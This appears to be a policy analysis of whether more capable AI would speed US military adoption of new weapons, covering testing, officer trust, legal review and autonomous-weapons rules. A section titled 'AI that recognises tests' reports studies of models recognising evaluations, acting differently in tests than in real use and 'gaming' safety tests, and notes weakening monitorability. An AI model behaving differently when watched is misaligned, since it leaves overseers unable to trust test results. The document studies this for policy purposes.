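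The Pentagon has not yet adopted some available testing methods. GAO found in December 2025 that policies for its two main acquisition routes largely left out practices such as involving testers early and using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. By August 2026 the Pentagon had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Better AI may not shorten testing much if test policy gives programmes little reason to use it.

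Suppose the 20 months of testing in the example consist of six months of live trials, four of waiting for a range, four of analysis and reporting, and six of repairs and repeat tests. If AI cut the analysis and reporting to half a month and halved the time for repairs and repeat tests, testing would take 13.5 months. If the Pentagon then doubled the number of test ranges, which might end the wait and halve the time for live trials, testing would take 6.5 months. These figures are invented, but with them, doubling the ranges would save about as much time as AI would.

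### What simulators leave out

A simulator contains only what its makers know or guess about the world, and enemies try to do things its makers did not expect. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide heat. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

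AI could play the enemy in a simulator and try millions of tricks, which might well include the cardboard boxes. Testers would still have to check how the real camera responded to a real box, because the simulated camera might make different mistakes. Any weapon that has to recognise things will probably still need live exercises against people who are trying to win.

Electronic warfare is hard to simulate for a related reason. A simulator can reproduce a known jammer fairly well, but armies keep the details of their jammers secret and can change them after a test. Steckler attributes the Switchblade drone's poor performance in Ukraine to limits in its initial testing, which left it unprepared for the jamming there. More simulated flights would not have helped if the simulator had assumed the same weak jamming as the original tests.

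### The Pentagon's smaller test office

While AI has been improving, the Pentagon has cut back the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026. According to the lawmakers' letter, the office's budget was cut by almost 80%.

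Hegseth's stated reasons were that the office had redundant functions that held back the rapid deployment of weapons, and that he expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He later said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This is a serious argument because troops can also die when a weapon they need is still being tested.

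But the office now checks much less. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some left the list because their testing was complete or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. GAO's June 2026 review found that in February the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier, the faster acquisition route. This is partly because of the cuts and partly because the law does not explicitly give the office responsibility for that route. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some required tests.

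The review also found gaps in the office's expertise in electronic warfare, one of the areas where simulation is least able to make up for them. It identified a higher risk of fielding weapons with undocumented faults but, as Defense News points out, did not confirm any cases of this.

The cuts could shorten the lag for some weapons and lengthen it for others. Major programmes still need the director's approval and report, so they may have to wait for an overloaded staff. Weapons on the faster route can reach units sooner if nobody examines them closely. But if a unit then finds that its new jammer doesn't work, the earlier delivery hasn't sped up adoption.

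AI could take over some of the lost work, and the lawmakers asked the Pentagon how it would measure the office's success if automation supplemented its staff. But AI would first need the test data, and the remaining staff lost access to the central store of that data for about two months when the reorganisation stopped a support contract.

### AI that recognises tests

More capable AI could also make testing take longer. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen needs fewer tests than one that also picks the target and plans the route. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog or jamming, make 1,024 combinations.

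A less familiar problem is that advanced AI may be able to tell a test from real use. A missile cannot, so realistic tests are a fair guide to how it will perform in combat. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study published by OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that AI models often state that they are being evaluated and guess why. The ability can also appear quickly. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

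A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Its results did shift substantially when it was told what the test was for, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

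These were not military tests, but the result matters for any calculation like the rule of three. If a model behaves differently in trials, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in trials, but not in war. Running more of the same trials would not help. Testers would have to make the trials harder to distinguish from real operations or check the results against a long period of supervised use, and either would take time.

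Militaries could also field the AI early and monitor it closely, but that may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

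This applies to AI that plans operations or controls weapons with little supervision, not to an AI-designed missile that carries no AI or a simple program that spots tanks in a video. More capable AI could therefore shorten testing for the weapons it designs while lengthening testing for the AI itself, unless testing and monitoring methods improve as fast as the models do.

### Evidence that would settle it

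Test records could show what share of testing time AI could reduce, if programmes logged how many days they spent on live trials, waiting for a range, analysing data and repairing faults. AI could shorten testing a great deal if most of the days went on analysis and repairs, but if most went on trials and waiting, the Pentagon would gain more from new ranges than from AI.

Simulators need a stricter test. Before each series of live trials, engineers could file the simulator's predictions with an independent office, including those for trials against a jamming team that did not help build the simulator. If a simulator kept predicting the failures correctly across many weapons, Congress would have a good reason to let simulation replace some live trials. For AI that might recognise when it is being tested, evaluators should compare its failure rate in trials with its failure rate during the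 first year of supervised use.

Analysts could also compare the 15 fast-track efforts that the test office oversees with the 95 or so that it does not, by counting the serious faults that units discover in each group after delivery. The comparison would be imperfect, because the office may have chosen to oversee the riskiest programmes. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed its public reports from its website, so outsiders would now struggle to make the comparison.

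## Would commanders and institutions trust capable systems sooner?

A system that has passed its tests adds little until commanders are willing to rely on it. Sceptics doubt that better AI would make them willing sooner. They argue that officers come to trust equipment by using it and watching others use it, which takes months or years of exercises and deployments. Someone also has to be accountable when the equipment fails, and an AI can't be disciplined. If the sceptics are right, commanders would take about as long to accept a very accurate model as a mediocre one.

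This argument mixes several kinds of trust. An officer deciding whether to rely on a drone that picks out tanks may doubt its competence, meaning how often it picks the right vehicle on an ordinary day. The officer may also doubt how it will behave under attack, when the enemy jams it or puts out decoys. Even an officer with neither doubt may worry about accountability, meaning who takes the blame if the drone hits a bus.

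AI can help show that a system is competent by producing and analysing test results faster, though a given standard of reliability still requires a minimum number of trials. How the system will behave under attack is harder to establish, because enemies keep changing their methods. Accountability depends on rules about who is responsible for what, which a defence ministry could settle in a week or leave unsettled for years, however well the system performs.

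### The captain who put off an update

Distrust added to the lag when the warship captain delayed an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. Steckler blames the captain's uncertainty on a lack of doctrine and training. This is plausible, because a crew under missile attack already knows the old program and has little chance to learn how a new one behaves.

But the story comes from one unnamed defence official. It leaves out what the software did, how long the captain waited and whether the update was any good. The captain may have doubted the AI's competence, or worried about how it would behave under attack or what would happen to a captain whose new software missed a missile.

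The Navy made other changes quickly in the same waters. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that by January 2025 its forces had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick tactical and software updates. Some of the Navy's changes were easy to understand. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes crews adjusting their systems to look for the speeds of the weapons they faced, rather than those expected from China or Russia. The captain's hesitation may have been about AI specifically rather than about changing software during a war, though one case can't establish that.

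### What senior officers want from AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment on what makes officers trust AI. Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will choose its future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to his summary in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war against an equal adversary and rated their trust in each system. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, such as how precise the system was, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

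Trust was higher for systems that performed better, averaging 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and the worst outcome lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the best. These results contradict the strong claim that better performance can't increase trust.

Control and oversight also affected trust. Officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, almost as much as going from moderate to maximum precision. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted precision above 95% for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable, which suggests that very good performance can partly make up for missing accountability.

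Officers' trust showed no clear difference based on whether rivals such as China also used the technology. Pentagon leaders often justify faster adoption by pointing to a race, but that argument may do little to make officers trust the systems.

The experiment told officers how precise each system was and how many people it killed. In reality they would have to find this out themselves or believe someone who claimed to know, and much of the delay probably comes from that. The experiment also used a small, unrepresentative sample and predates today's models by three years. In November 2023 Lushenko gave a similar survey to nearly 500 students training to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and accepted less accuracy, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission. But these students won't run the armed forces for many years.

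Officers may also use AI before they trust it. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that they can approve weapons they don't trust. Orders can therefore bring forward the first use of AI without any change in trust. Orders are less able to make that use effective, because sceptical operators may intervene so often that the AI gives them little advantage.

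### People who trust too early

The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If this bias is common, commanders and institutions may come to trust capable systems much sooner than the sceptics expect.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. In 2022 they gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and people could change their answers. People moderately familiar with AI seemed the easiest for it to persuade. They had an estimated 29% chance of changing their answer after its advice, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar.

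*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

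Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the cadets also answered three years later than the public. None of the cadets had to make the decision in combat.

A single sentence about testing affected how often cadets changed their answers, which is the result most relevant to the adoption lag. They changed them 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from experience, from confidence, which can come from faith in the people who built and tested a system. If officers can gain confidence from other people's testing, they don't all need years of their own experience. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office could then speed up delivery but slow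 acceptance, because officers would have less reason to believe that anyone had checked the systems.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust. The number of trials they analysed is about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

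Some leaders want to defer to AI as soon as it is good enough. Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argued in July 2026 that the military should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). He reasoned that people get tired and frightened, and are imperfect even at their best. He added that one has to be confident that the AI is better, and called for testing and plenty of practice for operators.

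In 2024 Kendall rode in an F-16 that AI was flying against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and he judged the contest roughly even, Defense One reported. The flight was evidence that AI was competent at one kind of manoeuvring, but not that it could cope with jamming or tell a soldier from a farmer, and telling them apart is a large part of deciding whom to kill.

More reliable AI could make people trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because checking seems pointless when the machine is nearly always right. People might therefore accept better AI quickly, partly because they had stopped looking for its mistakes. The Army targeter who kept clicking "accept" on Maven's suggestions had started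 using AI, but he may not have been using it well.

### What could speed trust up

Visible success seems to build trust in AI when people badly need the technology, and in Ukraine trust appears to follow performance fairly closely. A 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said AI was in use almost everywhere, though it could make mistakes. Ukraine has not handed whole missions over to AI, because people still outperform fully autonomous drones. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

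The US Army was slower to learn from success. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, and the commander of the aviation brigade involved said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army still spent much of the next two decades treating drones as support for helicopter pilots. A good record may do little to persuade an organisation that feels safe and whose most respected members would lose status from the change.

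Advanced AI could help build trust by explaining itself in plain language. The warship captain could have asked the new software how it would handle three drones and a missile arriving together. But an answer can be convincing and wrong. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that making users check the output themselves works better. A crew could do this by running the new software on recordings of past attacks and comparing its choices with their own. AI could prepare such a rehearsal in hours, which might be the best way to turn greater capability into earlier trust. The rehearsal would still not show how the software would respond to a new enemy tactic.

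Wide civilian use of AI has a less certain effect. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public sample and were more excited by it, but they were less willing to believe it was more accurate than people. More of the public agreed than disagreed that it was, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. Experience with chatbots may therefore make officers readier to try military AI and also quicker to notice its errors. They learn little from it about how AI will perform under jamming. Frequent updates could also undo some of the benefit of this experience, since a crew that has spent six months learning how one model behaves may find that its replacement behaves differently.

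### When the state and its supplier distrust each other

Institutions also have to trust the companies that supply the AI. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then fell out with the company over the terms of use, even though it found Claude useful.

Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused two days later. He formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The removal order came ten days after Hegseth's demand, whereas bringing Claude into military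 use had taken more than a year.

The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had good grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The ruling keeps restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

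Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

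A better model might not have prevented this dispute. Greater capability would have given the Pentagon more reason to compromise, but also more reason to worry about depending on a company that restricts its product. Anthropic would have had more to fear from the uses it wanted to rule out. Agreeing on terms before a model enters military systems and keeping a second supplier ready would probably do more to prevent delays in adoption than further improving accuracy.

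### Measuring trust by what crews do

Surveys record what people say about hypothetical systems, so records of real use would be better evidence. Armed forces could log when each unit got an AI tool, when the crew first switched it on and when they began using it routinely. They could also log how often crews overruled it and whether they were right to. If more accurate versions reached routine use sooner in units with the same training and the same rules about blame, capability would be speeding up trust. If the wait shortened only when the rules about blame changed, accountability would be the main cause of the delay.

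A navy could also run an experiment with a low-risk update. It could give some captains the test results, let others rehearse with recordings of past attacks, and give a third group a written statement of who would be responsible for a failure. If it assigned captains to the groups at random, it could see which of these led them to install the update sooner. The navy would have to include some faulty recommendations in later exercises, because otherwise a captain who installed the update at once and never checked its output would count as a success.

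## Can legal review and senior approval keep pace?

A captain who trusts a new targeting update may still have to wait for a lawyer to clear it. Many armed forces have promised to check, before they adopt a new weapon, whether they could lawfully use it. The United States also requires top Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons, a step known as senior review.

Legal review and senior approval probably add little time to a ten-year missile programme, because lawyers can work while engineers are designing and testing. But when engineers can make a change in an afternoon, a month-long review accounts for most of the delay.

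### What the lawyers ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews, so legal review may not delay adoption in many countries.

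The United States has not joined the protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of its own policy. The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Army Regulation 27-53 gives the Army's reviews to one headquarters office, the National Security Law Division. Two Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the system in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A US reviewer asks three questions:

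1. Is the purpose of the weapon's design to cause unnecessary suffering?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate?
3. Does it fall into a category that the law prohibits?

If the weapon passes, the lawyer also considers limits on its use and may recommend particular training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

These questions should be fairly easy to answer for an AI-designed missile with a familiar warhead and no AI on board, but they are harder for a weapon that uses AI to recognise targets. Buchan writes that reviewers must understand how developers trained the system, the test results and the system's likely effects, so they need technical experts. Even the experts can't always explain why a neural network produces a particular output. Its training data may be biased or incomplete, it may go on learning after the tests, and an enemy could disguise a school bus as a military vehicle to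 fool it. If the experts can't settle these doubts, reviewers may have to reject the weapon or restrict it to defence, predictable surroundings or direct human control.

Buchan also argues that without a technical explanation, a very good test record may be due more to luck than judgement. This seems slightly too strict, because luck is unlikely to explain thousands of correct choices in varied tests. But those tests are weak evidence of how a system would handle a trick they didn't include, and new tricks are the usual reason for an urgent update.

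Unlike Article 36, the American rules require legal review only for weapons and weapon systems, not for other "means" of warfare. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs as means of warfare because they suggest targets to human analysts. A program like Maven could therefore reach US troops without the review that the protocol requires of its parties, unless American lawyers treated it as an integral part of a weapon system.

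### Which weapons go to the top

Senior review comes on top of legal review. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
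| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile salvo | No |
| Supervised weapon that protects a crewless boat from enemy drones | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical force | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own | Yes |

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons at all, so an AI that breaks into enemy networks needs no senior review either.

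Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, which for a major programme starts at Milestone B. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the programme has a test plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The same group must approve the weapon again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the tests, the crews' training, the doctrine and the full legal review must be in place.

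A new version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require a report to Congress, but Congress has added its own reporting requirements in its annual defence acts.

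It is hard to say how long a senior review takes. In 2019 the Pentagon said it had not yet required one for any weapon. One reason may be that the original 2012 directive didn't explain how to start a review, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied authorising one. Some weapons may have gone through senior review since 2019 without a public announcement.

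Armed forces can also avoid senior review by having a person decide whether to attack. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission autonomously, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes that decision. If a drone has no mode intended for autonomous attack, units can receive it without senior approval. Senior review is therefore more likely to delay the use of a drone's autonomy than the delivery of the drone.

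The boundary isn't always clear. Just Security describes a swarm that a brigade sends to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. An operator selected that formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the scattered tanks one by one. The directive says that a particular model of tank is too broad to count as a selected group, so the swarm can't attack every tank of the right type, but it doesn't say what happens when a group breaks up. AI could find this gap in seconds, but an official would have to decide how to fill it.

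### Tyres on tanks

McKee and Colclough recount a similar problem that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors stop recognising them as military targets. Engineers can write an update, but the enemy will change its disguise again. To stay useful, the weapon may need new software within hours.

To retrain the model, the engineers first need pictures of tanks with tyres on them. They then have to test whether it recognises the disguised tanks and whether it now mistakes other things for tanks, such as a lorry carrying tyres. Someone must also decide whether the change needs a new legal review. If it does, the file goes to headquarters and the unit has to wait for a decision.

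Under the Army's rule, a modification by soldiers invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The opinion seems to remain valid after this update, because the weapon still attacks tanks with the same warhead. But Directive 3000.09 also lists changes in algorithms and expected countermeasures as possible grounds for another senior review, and this update involves both. Whether it needs that review depends on how broadly the officials wrote their first approval. The update is probably covered if they approved a weapon that would be retrained against new disguises, but may not be if they approved one fixed model.

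International lawyers make roughly the same distinction. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as turning a program that defends its own network into one that attacks the enemy's, but not after making a drone lighter to save fuel. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, suggests borrowing a standard that experts proposed for cyber weapons, which requires a review for "significant changes" but not for minor ones that don't alter operational effects. Australia plans to go further and review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives.

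It is difficult to know in advance whether retraining will be a minor change. A few hundred new pictures could leave the weapon's behaviour almost the same or make it fire at tractors. It would make more sense to judge an update by the new model's behaviour than by how much code changed. In the first review, lawyers could set limits such as the permitted kinds of target and the highest acceptable error rate on a standard set of images that includes buses and ambulances. An update that stayed within those limits would have to be recorded but would not need a new legal opinion. The enemy's next disguise might not resemble anything in the image set, so the limits would have to be strict and new images would have to be added often.

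The table gives invented times, in hours, for the tank update. "Prior approval" means that the first review already covered this kind of retraining.

| Step | No changes | With AI | With prior approval | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect images and retrain | 48 | 4 | 48 | 4 |
| Test | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Prepare the legal file | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for headquarters | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
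| Install | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 180 | 113 | 84 | 40 |

On these numbers, changing the rules saves more time than AI does. If the enemy changed its disguise every four days, AI alone would deliver each update too late. The two together cut a week to 40 hours, but that is still longer than the scenario allows, so testing would have to get faster too. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by calling for automated testing tools whenever feasible after a software change. It also requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

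### Moving the decision closer to the front

McKee and Colclough think the Army's central office cannot keep up with innovation on the battlefield. They propose three remedies, none of which would abolish legal review.

One proposal would let lawyers in units do the first review, with headquarters giving final approval as the weapon matures. A brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers were still experimenting, and lower levels of command could receive more authority during a war. This would make the review faster, and the lawyer would know what the soldiers had changed. But a brigade's lawyer may not know much about neural networks. Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they would always have the knowledge, or access to experts, that an AI weapon requires.

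McKee and Colclough would also let regional commands approve certain categories of change. Headquarters might review a base system once and leave later modifications to lawyers in the region. This looks like the best answer to the tank problem, because it removes the wait without leaving the whole judgement to a brigade. Vestner and Borgesano describe a partial precedent in Germany, which reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of the operation that will use them. McKee and Colclough recognise that the Army would still have to define what counts as a substantial modification.

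The remaining remedy is a streamlined board at headquarters that could set priorities and fast-track critical cases, with AI screening and ranking the requests. This would be the easiest to introduce because it needs little new authority, but it would probably help least. Suppose the board could finish ten reviews a month and received fifteen. Ranking would get the urgent ones done first, but the backlog would still grow by five a month unless AI also shortened the reviews.

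### What AI could prepare and who would sign

AI could do much of the work of a legal review. It could collect test results, find earlier opinions on similar weapons, and draft a document that links each legal requirement to the evidence for it. It might be most useful for comparing an updated model with the old one. Both models could process the same million images, and AI could pick out every case in which only one would have fired. A lawyer could then look at the fifty most worrying cases instead of reading a general assurance that the update was safe.

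AI might also make up for the brigade lawyer's lack of technical knowledge by explaining the test results and answering questions about them. The risk is automation bias, since a tired lawyer might approve a fluent draft as readily as the Army targeter accepted Maven's suggestions. Having a second AI system from a different supplier argue against approval would help, as would sending the lawyer some drafts with deliberate mistakes.

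An accountable person would still have to make the decision. Under Pentagon policy, an authorised attorney conducts the legal review, and named officials give senior approval. Only government employees and serving troops can sit on the working group that advises those officials. Much of what they decide also requires more than technical judgement. AI can estimate that a new model will mistake one tractor in 2,000 for a tank, but someone has to decide whether that is acceptable near a farming village, and answer for it afterwards. Keeping the decision with a person need not cause a long delay, since making it might take an hour. Most of the delay is likely to come from preparing the file and waiting for the right person to read it.

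More capable AI could also lengthen that wait, as it could the wait for test ranges, by producing more designs and updates.

### The overdue directive

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. If the update is still unfinished, drafting is unlikely to be the cause. Existing AI could produce a competent draft in minutes, but officials would still have to agree on what the rules should be.

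The White House also ordered a yearly review of the directive, which is its first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The previous update took more than ten years, so annual updates would be much faster, though perhaps still too slow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy on this technology is out of date six months later (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

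A revision could speed up approval by exempting more weapons or defining more clearly when retraining needs a review. But CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of systems that finds and attacks a target, which might bring more software under the rules. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he isn't very worried about the changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

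### The Senate's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS adds that Congress would receive incident reports and details of safety testing. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee isn't trying to stop adoption.

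If senior review were written into law, the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not set it aside. The final text would determine whether the deputy secretary could still waive it in an emergency.

Some of the draft rules might save time later. If a weapon recorded why it chose each target, a lawyer could compare an update with the old version much more easily, and data on near misses would show which changes needed closer review. Other rules would add work, and the Pentagon may not have the staff to do it, because the draft relies on an operational testing office that has shrunk.

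### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon is also short of people to write its common rules for AI. Its Responsible AI programme is meant to speed up adoption by giving troops reason to trust the systems, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026, the office that runs the programme had only three staff, according to Oliverio, while the department counted 378 uses of AI.

Those three people don't have to approve all 378, since the armed services carry out most of the work, and the office doesn't conduct weapons legal reviews. The vacancies therefore don't directly delay any particular weapon, but they make it harder to produce shared guidance and tools, which would save each service from creating its own. The council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's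 findings. During that time, Air Force officials struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing problem.

AI could draft the guidance and keep a list of what each service has tried, but it couldn't make the council meet. The council's officials blamed the gap on other priorities.

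### Timing a real update

The Army could run the tank scenario as an exercise. An opposing team would choose a disguise in secret. Observers would record how many hours each step took, from when a drone first missed a target until it had new software. The organisers would randomly give each legal team AI to prepare the file, authority to approve the change locally, both, or neither. They would also plant a serious fault in a few of the updates, such as one that made the drone's model also fire at lorries carrying tyres.

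If the teams with AI approved good updates sooner than the teams without it and caught as many of the faults, AI would be shortening the review. If only local authority made a clear difference, policy would be the main cause of the delay. A team that approved every update within an hour, including the faulty ones, would be keeping pace only because it had stopped checking them.

Senior review happens too rarely for such an experiment, so outsiders would need figures from the Pentagon. The Pentagon could publish how many weapons it reviewed, how many received waivers, and the median number of days from submission to decision, without naming the weapons. Hegseth's counter-drone memo, which Vincent reported, already requires officials to record each delay or refusal. Extending that rule to legal and senior reviews would show how many days a file spent in preparation and how many waiting for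 a signature.

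## Can AI speed up changes in doctrine and organisation?

Even after lawyers clear a new drone and commanders trust it, units may use it much as they used the equipment it replaced. To get more out of it, an army usually has to change its doctrine, and often its unit structure and career paths too. AI can already help people write a manual faster, but this changes how the army fights sooner only if writing the manual was causing the delay.

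### From an idea to a habit

Suppose an army wants every infantry company to have its own drone pilots. It normally starts with a concept, a reasoned guess about how such a company would fight, and has a few units try it in exercises. Doctrine writers turn what seems to work into a draft manual, the rest of the army comments on it, and a general approves it. Schools then rewrite their courses, and companies practise until they use the new method even when tired and under fire. Meanwhile, officials have to redesign the company to add posts for the pilots and for someone to repair the drones.

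Drafting tools mainly shorten the writing, though they can also help sort comments and prepare courses. Field Manual 3-0, the US Army's main manual on operations, needed many more months of work after it had a full draft. *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow's Army doctrine* (Stenson, 2021) reports that six retired generals spent a week in May 2021 looking for flaws in that draft. The staff planned to revise it, send it round the Army twice for comment and publish it 13 months after the generals met, but it came out four months late, in October 2022. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine staff, mentioned writers working on a text for six or eight months before they learn how other people read it. On those figures, an AI that produced the first draft instantly would have saved roughly 30% of the time from the start of writing to publication.

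Much of the rest of the process is argument. In a memoir on The Days Forward, an Army doctrine writer recalls that students had to defend their ideas in papers and debates, and that drafts then went to meetings of very senior generals. AI could summarise the generals' objections overnight, but the generals would still have to settle them. The arguing may also help, since officers are probably more likely to follow doctrine they helped to shape.

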